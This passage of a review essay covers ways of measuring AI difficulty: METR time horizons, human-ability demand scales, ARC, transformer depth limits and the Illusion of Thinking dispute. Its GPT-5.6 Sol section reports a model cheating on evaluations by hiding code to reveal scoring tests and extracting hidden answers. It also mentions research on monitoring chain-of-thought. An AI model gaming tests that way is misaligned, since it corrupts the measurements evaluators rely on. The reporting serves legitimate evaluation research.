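If we take the week as 40 hours and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, horizons would reach a working month of 167 hours around the middle of 2027. The original seven-month trend put this in 2030. Both dates apply to self-contained tasks like METR's, not to every month-long job, since most work that takes a person months involves other people. The note on limits points out that a three-year horizon might mean managing for three years with feedback from a boss, or without any. No task in the set involves repeated contact with a person, so the data cannot distinguish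 between the two.

### Running out of long tasks

The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR calculates a 95% confidence interval for each one by repeatedly resampling its tasks and results and refitting the curve. For Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old task set, the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, it ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes Rein's warning on Twitter that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

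The intervals are wide because METR has few tasks that the best models fail. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had timed people successfully completing five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

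With so few long tasks, a handful of results can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. When METR dropped the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, five machine-learning research tasks that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. METR attributes the strong results to Opus 4.6 being particularly good at that kind of work.

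The November update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. This allows METR to report a horizon of about a week, but the new task lengths are partly estimates. Timing several skilled people on a task that takes weeks would be very expensive, and many of them might fail or give up.

### Who the baseliners are

Because the unit is human time, the result depends on which people METR pays to do the tasks. The March note estimates that 80% of single attempts are within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging attempts helps, since the geometric mean of four would be within a factor of about 1.65 80% of the time. But many long tasks have only an estimate and no attempts to average.

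Errors like these bias the results for the best models upward. Some of the tasks with the longest recorded times will be there because their times were overestimated, so a model that passes them gets credit for longer tasks than it has done. The March note's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, although the true change could be zero.

Systematic differences in human times matter more than random ones. METR's baseliners are skilled, but the best engineers at an AI company would be faster, as would someone who already knew the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), shifting human times by the usual difference between people moved the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28–47%,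 because someone giving up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that.

These choices hardly affect the growth rate. In METR's formula, success depends only on the ratio *h*/*t*. If the baseliners had all taken twice as long, every *t* and every *h* would double, and the horizon's doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

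This protection fails if the error changes with the length of the task. If the people who did METR's long tasks were more skilled than those who did its short ones, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical engineer, and the chart would understate recent progress. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. One of METR's researchers has pointed out that the estimated lengths of long tasks could cause a similar error in either direction.

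### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In some runs, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score the task. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

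METR normally marks such runs as failures, and doing so gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, at least nine times the length of the longest task in the set. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then had no results for several of the long tasks on which it most needed data.

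GPT-5.6 Sol behaved the same way in all three calculations, and only the standard of success changed. If any passing mark counts, the model was very good at getting one, but METR had not timed people at finding loopholes, so the human times do not measure how hard that is. Counting the runs in which the model cheated as failures makes the most sense for measuring programming skill, but it may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly.

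METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research. By then, the time horizon no longer added much to METR's other evidence.

### Other kinds of work

METR's headline figures are for software and related research, and horizons in other domains can be very different. The note on limits reports that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar, but those for visual computer use, where a model has to work from what it sees on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models saw poorly. In late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours for software but only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A two-minute task in a kitchen was therefore much harder for that model than a two-minute task at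 a keyboard, as Moravec would have expected.

A horizon can differ between domains and still be meaningful in each, provided that longer tasks are harder. In some collections of tasks, longer tasks are not consistently harder for AI. In SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly follow the hours of work involved, and according to the note, the result is still unexplained. But price is only a stand-in for time, so the result does not show that time is unrelated to success. Nguyen and Fithian cite more direct evidence from two studies that found little relationship between human time and AI success, one on questions about videos and the other on a broad range of economically useful tasks.

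Task length also doesn't capture difficulties that automatically scored tests leave out. METR has found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program runs checks on it. The November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models that can do week-long programming tasks also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which can take much less time.

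*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their internal work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from the chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations convert scores on a general index of AI ability into hours, so they are not METR's own measurements. The comparison is also between tidy tests and work that depends on knowing a company's code and people. The gap is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a one-week horizon can take over a week of somebody's job, an assumption METR has also warned against.

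### Is there a common unit of difficulty?

In *The "Length" of "Horizons"* (2025), Adam Scholl raises a more basic objection. He doubts that hours can measure all kinds of difficulty on a single scale. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes no sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand is hard because of the energy it takes, while persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine is hard for entirely different reasons. A time horizon also doesn't seem to explain what made Isaac Newton more productive than other people.

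METR's rules for choosing tasks exclude some of these examples. Shovelling a canal and solving the thousand maths problems fail because many people can share the work. Shannon's discovery is a single piece of work, but it fails the requirement that a program can mark the result. Scholl regards this requirement as a problem in itself, because if we can write down in advance what a solution looks like, we usually already know a good deal about how to find it. Companies can also train models on tasks that a program can mark, so tests made of such tasks may systematically overstate what AI can do.

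One commenter on the essay replies that METR's case is empirical. Researchers found that language models' errors in predicting text fall steadily as developers train larger models on more data, and that models that predict text better also do better on a wide range of tasks, though they had no theory to explain why. A regular relationship between human time and AI success could also be useful for prediction, even if hours are not a natural unit of difficulty. Scholl accepts that odd measures sometimes work, but thinks the evidence for time horizons is weaker and doubts that either relationship helps much in predicting when AI will transform the world.

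We can now check the reply against 20 months of further data. In March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour, and doubling every seven months would have raised it to about seven hours by November 2026. The actual figure was about a working week. Horizons kept growing exponentially, as the trend implied, but much faster than predicted. This supports using the measure to follow progress on software, but not using the trend to predict precise dates.

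Scholl also likened using such simple tests to predict transformative AI to using skill at grocery shopping to predict skill at discovering new mathematics. Since then, AI systems have in fact discovered new mathematics as their software horizons grew. But those discoveries also fit Scholl's view that AI does best where the standard of success is clear.

The empirical reply is persuasive only for kinds of task where somebody has tested whether human time predicts AI success. Nobody has shown that it does for discoveries or expeditions, so the reply does not cover Shannon and Amundsen, and the results for video questions show that the relationship can fail. Even within software, equal steps on the scale need not be equal gains in ability. For example, a model can cross the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes with hardly any improvement. Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities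 generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature.

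## Difficulty scales based on human abilities

A completion time does not show whether a task needs rare knowledge or a long chain of logic. Another way to measure difficulty by human standards is to grade how much of each ability a task requires, using a separate demand scale for each ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced 18 demand scales, and Nature published a revised version of the paper in 2026.

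Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, from natural science to everyday facts. The last two, volume and atypicality, cover what makes a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to read and complete the question. A question that asks for ten easy sums, and is marked correct only if all ten answers are right, is harder than a question that asks for one, but it needs no more quantitative reasoning, so only its volume is higher. Atypicality is higher for questions that are unlikely to have appeared online or in textbooks. A 19th number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

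Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 (no demand) to "5+", and a rubric describes each level with three example questions. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test taker must say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate a 4 for understanding minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

People took 30 to 60 minutes to grade 50 questions on one scale, so grading all 16,108 questions on all 18 scales by hand would take at least 2,900 hours. Zhou and colleagues instead gave the rubrics to GPT-4o, which reasoned step by step about each question and then chose a whole number. The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

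To check GPT-4o's grades, five members of the team graded a sample of 900 questions, with three people grading each question, and discussed any large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. GPT-4o therefore seems to apply the rubrics much as their writers do. This does not show that the levels are correct, and Zhou and colleagues say that no ground truth exists for them.

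### One question and its profile

In one question in the set, Miranda proportionally enlarges a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long until it is 10 cm wide, and the solver has to choose the new length from ten options. The width grows by a factor of 2.5, so the answer is 15 cm. In the supplement to the Nature version, Zhou and colleagues report that the highest demand in the question's demand profile is for knowledge of formal sciences such as mathematics, which people and GPT-4o both rated at level 2. The profile also includes an unguessability of 90%, because one random guess in ten would be right.

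An AI model has an ability profile on the same 18 scales. To estimate one ability, Zhou and colleagues take the questions that demand no other ability at a higher level, calculate the model's success rate at each level, and fit a falling curve much like METR's. The model's ability is the level at which the curve reaches 50%. Llama-3.1-405B's estimated ability for knowledge of natural science is 4.3, based on 3,785 questions.

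The model answered 62% of those questions correctly. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the 699 questions at level 5, the model's average score would fall below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not change.

The simplest way to predict success is to compare the two profiles. For each ability *a* and demand *d*, one formula in the supplement calculates

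1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*)))

For Miranda's question, a model with an ability of 4 in formal science gets 0.88, and one with an ability of 1 gets 0.27. The formula combines this value with the values for the other demands and a term for guessing. It uses an average that gives extra weight to low values, because lacking a single ability can make a model fail.

### Predicting success on new questions

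A trained predictor does better than the formula. Zhou and colleagues trained one for each of 15 models, using each question's 18 demands and its unguessability. They measured each predictor by its AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right receives a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The averages below give more weight to the stronger models.

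| Information used by the predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full text of the question, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Volume, atypicality and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o's single rating of difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The profiles are therefore informative, and they predict performance on new material more accurately than a language model that reads the whole question. But much of the result comes from volume, atypicality and unguessability, which are not abilities. The profiles' advantage over a single rating also shrinks from 0.11 on familiar tasks to 0.05 on new benchmarks, where predictions would be most useful.

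Predictions for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, were among the least accurate on new benchmarks, at 0.71, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions. All 15 models are now old, and the shortage would matter more for current models. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, gives an accuracy of about 88% for models like GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the share of correct predictions.

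Profiles can also explain results that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a mathematics benchmark, and 13.3% on the hard half, so its scores could be used to support opposite claims about whether it can reason. Most of the reasoning demands in the easy half are around level 3, while more of those in the hard half are at level 4. The model's ability lies in this range, so a small rise in demand causes a large drop in its score.

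### Anchoring levels to the world population

The levels are meant to reflect human ability. By Zhou and colleagues' rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l*−1) can solve a question at level *l*, which is one in ten at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They based the rule on education statistics and applied it to every scale without testing people on the questions.

Some of the results are implausible. One person in ten would get Miranda's question right by guessing. People and GPT-4o both gave a 5 for understanding minds to another question, about a celebrity deciding whether to deny gossip. The question has four options, so a quarter of people would get it right by guessing. GPT-4o also answered it correctly.

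In February 2026, Romero and colleagues proposed to fix the levels by estimating what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. If that share is *p*, the level is

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

where *B* is the factor by which the share falls with each level. With *B* = 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. The paper also gives an older version of the formula that puts every question half a level higher, so anyone comparing levels has to check which version produced them.

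Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start with groups that have taken tests. They use two international school surveys, PISA and TIMSS, and an online reasoning test called ICAR, whose main sample had an average age of 26 and was mostly American. They add a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a health study that enrolled people aged 40 to 69. The last source is a set of 401 questions that 189 residents of Britain and the United States answered.

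A language model then converts each result into an estimate for the whole world population. In one PISA question, the number of steps a man takes per minute divided by the length of his pace in metres equals 140. Students have to calculate the walking speed of Bernard, whose pace is 0.80 metres. He takes 112 steps a minute, so he walks 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 km/h. Of the 15-year-olds who took the test, 19% got this right. The model is given the question, this percentage and a description of the students, and has to estimate what percentage of all people alive in 2025 would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and health, among other things. An estimate of 10% would put the question at level 1.

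Romero and colleagues could test this method only on a simpler problem, predicting a whole sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as women or the students of one country. The adjustment helped on ICAR, where the language models' predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for the subgroup's unadjusted result. It was useless or harmful on TIMSS, where the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points, while the unadjusted result was off by 12.9 points and ranked the questions more accurately.

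The method also worked much better for some countries than for others. Its predictions correlated with the real results at about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but at about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. This is a serious problem for a scale meant to represent the whole world, since most people live outside the countries where the method works.

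The estimates still suggest that a level means very different things on different scales. The factor *B* was about 32 for volume, 5 for knowledge and 1.7 for quantitative reasoning. Going from level 1 to level 5 would reduce the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 670 for knowledge but only nine for quantitative reasoning, instead of 10,000 for both. On the scale for understanding minds, questions with higher grades were easier for people, probably because there were too few questions for a good estimate. The exact values of *B* are doubtful, but a model's 4 in knowledge is probably not equivalent to its 4 in reasoning.

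### What "human level" leaves out

Whether a model has "passed human level" depends on which people it is compared with, and this is a real problem for the method to address. A model that answered half of all questions like Bernard's correctly would be far above the 19% that PISA's students scored, but presumably well below a group of engineers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts in the relevant field average about 70%, so "human level" there is a much more demanding standard than on a school test.

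A reference group that covers the whole world includes babies and people with dementia, so an AI system can reach its average more easily than that of healthy, educated adults. Romero and colleagues accept this and compare the world's population to the distance from the North Pole to the equator, which once defined the metre. The reference only has to fix the unit, and researchers can then place schoolchildren, engineers and AI models on the same scale.

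### Chollet's argument for a human standard

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet gives a more philosophical defence of measuring machines against people. He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. A chess program may play brilliantly but be unable to learn draughts. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its initial knowledge and the amount of experience it has had.

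A test that separates good learners from bad ones must favour some tasks over others, so its designers have to choose which skills to test. Chollet appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose the task is to predict the next symbol in a string of zeros and ones. After any opening, half of all possible strings continue with a zero and half with a one, so every method is right half the time on average, including one that always predicts the opposite of what the pattern suggests.

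Chollet proposes favouring tasks that matter to people and stating what knowledge a solver must start with. He chooses knowledge that psychologists think humans are born with or acquire very early, such as the ideas that objects persist and that agents have goals, along with small numbers and simple geometry. People and machines can then start with roughly the same knowledge.

His definition also uses program length. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over a range of tasks, of

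generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the shortest program for the full task that is missing from the shortest program for the training examples. If nothing is missing, the difficulty is zero, and success shows no intelligence. The measure combines computational and human standards, since difficulty is calculated from program length but the tasks and starting knowledge are chosen by reference to people.

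Chollet needs the theorems to show that a test has to favour human tasks, but they show only that it has to favour some tasks. A tester could instead give more weight to strings with short programs, without mentioning people. The length of a program depends on the reference machine, however, so the tester would also have to choose a machine, and no theorem can settle that choice. The better argument for Chollet's choice is practical. We know roughly what it means for a person to learn something quickly, and we can compare a machine with a person only if the test requires no knowledge that one of them lacks.

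### The ARC tests

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, puts the argument into practice. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change. The solver has to work out the rule, such as filling in every closed shape, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge, and because the rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, memorising old answers helps little.

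In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the first version within the organisers' limit on computing costs, and 88% with about 170 times as much computation. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and leading models initially scored below 10%. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54% in December 2025, and Google reported 85% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. The foundation replaced the puzzles in the third version with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

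Even on ARC-AGI-2, what counts as "easy for people" depends on the sample. At least two panel members solved each puzzle within two attempts, so the panel as a group scored 100%, but its average member scored about 60%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly below the average member, and Gemini 3 Deep Think scored well above the average but below the panel as a whole.

An ARC score also doesn't measure the quantity that Chollet defines. The puzzles limit how much prior knowledge a solver needs, but a model may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles, and the score alone doesn't reveal this. The foundation publishes the cost of each attempt alongside the scores, but this measures how efficiently a model solves a puzzle, not how efficiently it learned to do so.

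### Above the best human performance

A scale based on the share of people who succeed has a highest level. With *B* = 10, a question that only one person in the world could answer would be at about level 9.9. If nobody can answer a question, *p* is zero and the formula gives no level. For example, nobody had found the faster algorithm for 3SUM before an AI model did.

Zhou and colleagues' rubrics stop much earlier. They put everything from level 5 upwards in one category, so a tough exam question can get the same grade as an open research problem. Some models in the study still have estimated abilities above 5. These estimates come from extending the fitted curve beyond the difficulty of the questions, and they depend heavily on the assumption that success falls to zero by level 20.

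The proposed remedy is a second rubric for questions graded 5+, which would spread them over levels 5 to 10 and above. Because a rubric describes what a question requires, its levels could extend past the best human performance. But above the human range, nobody could check whether the step from level 11 to level 12 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, because there would be no human success rates to compare. The levels could still put questions in order if AI models consistently did worse on higher ones, though the evidence for the scale would then come from AI performance rather than human performance.

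### Do human rubrics miss what troubles machines?

People wrote the rubrics using human concepts, so the rubrics may not cover features that make a question difficult only for a machine. For example, two phrasings of a question will usually get the same grades on the rubrics, but a model may answer one correctly and fail the other. Zhou and colleagues list this sensitivity to wording among the reasons their predictions are imperfect.

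The table of predictors gives some evidence of how much the rubrics miss. The fine-tuned language model had the full text of each question as input and could learn any feature that made a model fail, including ones people would never think of. It did no better than the rubrics on familiar tasks and worse on new ones. If simple, common features missing from the rubrics caused failures, we would expect the fine-tuned model to have learned some of them and predicted better than the rubrics. The remaining errors could still reflect rarer or subtler problems, and a predictor that uses only the question text cannot detect causes specific to how a particular model works.

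Researchers can also add scales when the existing ones miss something. Atypicality is already partly such a scale, because it accounts for the possibility that a model saw a question during training. But the more scales researchers add for this reason, the less the scales reflect human abilities. A scale for the number of ways a model might misread a question's spelling could improve predictions, but an employer would learn nothing from it about what people find hard.

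### Choosing tasks because machines fail them

ARC's designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, and they find new ones each time models catch up. A critic can object that such a test covers only the remaining tasks of this kind, however few there are. A low score on the newest version would then be little evidence of how far AI is behind people in general. Narayanan raises the same objection to the standard examples of Moravec's paradox.

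Chollet replies that the benchmark is meant to find the tasks AI still fails. He has said that we will know general AI has arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On this view, the useful result is how difficult it has become to design the next test. This is a reasonable way to look for missing abilities, but it doesn't provide a scale, because scores of 10% on one version and 50% on an earlier one have no common unit. Progress within a version is easier to interpret. The designers chose the first set of puzzles in 2019, long before o3 existed, so the rise in scores to 88% on that set reflects a real change in what models could do, even if training on similar puzzles contributed.

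The general scales have a milder form of the same problem. Zhou and colleagues used only benchmarks on which models at about GPT-4's level scored below 75%. If this selection only added more questions at high levels, it would not affect the ability estimates. But if a benchmark's designers had kept the level-3 questions that models failed and thrown out those they passed, the success rate at level 3 would fall, and the models would appear less able than they are. Zhou and colleagues want to add very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, but in "less adversarial versions".

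## What is hard for a language model because of how it works

Some tasks that are easy for people and need very little computation are hard for a language model. Most language models are transformers, which produce text by repeating the same few steps. A tokenizer splits the text so far into tokens. The model passes the tokens through a fixed number of layers and gives every possible next token a probability. The software running the model then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each of these steps makes some tasks harder for the model.

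### Tokens and letters

A tokenizer's list of tokens comes from merging characters that often occur together, so a common word may be one token and a rare word several. It might split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives an ID number for each piece, which doesn't show how the piece is spelled. To count the r's, the model must have learned that the pieces contain one, zero and two r's. A child can count them by looking at the letters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, uses tokens to explain why language models got this question wrong until recently.

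Tokens are probably only part of the reason. *CharBench* (2025) tested leading models on counting and locating letters in words, and average accuracy on some of the tasks was only 43.6% and 32.3%. How a tokenizer split a word had little to do with whether models counted its letters correctly. The length of the word and the number of letters to count mattered more. Tokens had a clearer effect when models had to locate a letter, with lower accuracy for letters inside longer tokens.

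Tokenizers also differ between models. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" is nine tokens for Claude but five for Gemini or Grok. So a researcher who measures difficulty by the number of tokens a model writes is using a unit that varies between models.

### Layers and long chains of steps

In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position in the text draw on information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. Each layer handles all positions at once, so a transformer can do a great deal of work in parallel. But it can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it produces the next token, because it uses the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard.

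Suppose a prompt lists the roads between towns in random order and asks whether someone can drive from A to K. If the roads include A–F, F–C and C–K, the obvious method finds F, then C, then K, and each step needs the result of the one before. A faster method joins neighbouring roads into pairs in one round, joins those pairs in the next, and so on, so ten rounds cover a route of 1,024 roads. But longer routes still need more rounds, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives this as a type of problem that transformers cannot solve in general without written steps, if standard assumptions in complexity theory are true.

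*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the theory. Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that writes no intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates. TC⁰ lies within P, but as of August 2026 nobody had proved that it is smaller than P, so these limits are partly conjectural.

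Written steps get around the limit because each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. A model can write "A leads to F" and then start from F. The survey reports that an idealised transformer is still confined to TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. If the number can grow as any polynomial in that length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) adds that extra tokens do not help if they carry no information.

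These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) warns that training may not find that setting. Training did not find it in the experiment on four-digit multiplication described earlier.

To measure the limit for an actual model, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count basic operations instead of layers, because it is unclear what should count as one layer. They look for the longest sequence of operations in which each one needs the previous result. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, since a circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the totals. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the depth between one token and the next is at most

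11,322 + 20 · log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the sequence. Many of the operations are parts of long sums, so the number of reasoning steps that fit between two tokens is presumably far smaller.

Brown-Cohen and his colleagues want this number for safety reasons, because people can monitor a model's reasoning only if the model has to write it down. They show that the limit is specific to the design. In a recurrent network, which passes internal results from each token to the next, the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

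Experimental results are broadly consistent with the theory. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) limited three models to 32 tokens per answer on two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science, and the models still scored between 68% and 95%. Such questions seem to need few steps that depend on earlier ones.

*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tests models that must answer in a single pass and grades questions by how many tokens a separate reasoning model writes before answering them. On questions that needed reasoning, one-pass models with 27 billion parameters got 62–70% right and smaller ones got 53–60%. Every model scored 21 to 38 percentage points lower on these questions than on the others. Starting from a network already trained to reason made almost no difference, with one pair of models scoring 87.2% and 87.4% overall. Training a network to reason apparently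 helps only when it can write out tokens before answering.

### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that this training would make models more accurate when the task, the question and the answer were all likely to occur in ordinary text, even if the task had a single correct answer. Tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks supported the prediction. For example, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

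The same is true of rare versions of common tasks. A cipher that moves each letter 13 places forward in the alphabet turns "stay" into "fgnl", and one that moves each letter 12 places turns it into "efmk". Decoding either takes the same number of steps, and a person with a printed alphabet would find them equally tedious. But people often use the 13-place cipher online and hardly ever the 12-place one, and early models were much better at decoding the common one.

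These findings no longer fully hold for reasoning models, which developers train by trial and reward to write out a long series of steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. It scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at the much rarer task of using the second letters. But it wrote far more tokens for the second task, so the rarer task was still harder when measured by effort rather than accuracy.

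Some differences in accuracy also remained. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted it into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The exact figures are a poor guide to current models, but developers still start by training models on text, so some effect of this kind may well remain. The atypicality scale described in the previous section is an attempt to measure this effect.

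Reasoning models have improved quickly on logic puzzles, which require many dependent steps. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each failed all 200 puzzles in three sets, which included very hard sudokus and mazes. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always solved a hard sudoku variant called Snowflake, usually in under a minute. The comparison is imperfect because the October Snowflake puzzles came from a different generator.

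The ordinary sudokus were still much harder for the models. Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of tokens on 14 of 50, and some attempts by the two OpenAI models ended in a server error after up to 52 minutes. A higher token limit or a more reliable service might have raised these scores.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, the best-known argument that reasoning models have a basic limit. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules: the Tower of Hanoi, swapping rows of coloured checkers, restacking blocks, and a river crossing. In the river crossing, actors and their agents had to cross in a small boat, and no actor could be with someone else's agent unless their own agent was there too.

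The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each had 25 attempts at every size, without tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move meant failure.

On small puzzles, ordinary language models did about as well as reasoning models, or better, and wrote fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. Reasoning models also began to write less as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed completely, although they were usually well below their token limit.

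Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi before its first error. In a river crossing puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves, it made its first error at about the fourth. They also gave models the solution method for two puzzles, but this did not help on either. They concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

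*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, argued that the failures came from the design of the tests. Its most damaging point was that the study had marked models as failing some puzzles that were impossible, because six or more pairs cannot cross the river in a boat that holds three people.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases from a revised version of the paper and replied that their main finding still held, because most models already failed with three pairs. But when Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) replicated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, the model had little trouble with puzzles that used a two-person boat, the kind Apple had used for three pairs. The early failures were therefore a weakness of particular models, not of reasoning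 models in general.

Lawsen's second objection was about the length of the answers. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so the 4,095 moves for 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens, and the 8,191 moves for 13 disks take about 82,000, which is over the limit. The limit cannot explain failures at eight disks, where the solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before the limit, but suggests that they cut long answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

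This explains some failures on large puzzles, but not the typical failure at eight disks. According to the revised Apple paper, the first wrong move there came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. An answer that only stopped early would be incomplete but contain no wrong move. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a similar error by the small model Qwen3-4B on seven disks. After 22 correct moves, it made an illegal one, putting the fifth-smallest disk on top of the third-smallest. It then listed 40 more moves and wrote that the puzzle was finished after 63, although the solution takes 127.

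Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Performance got worse when two copies of the model took turns, because they often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

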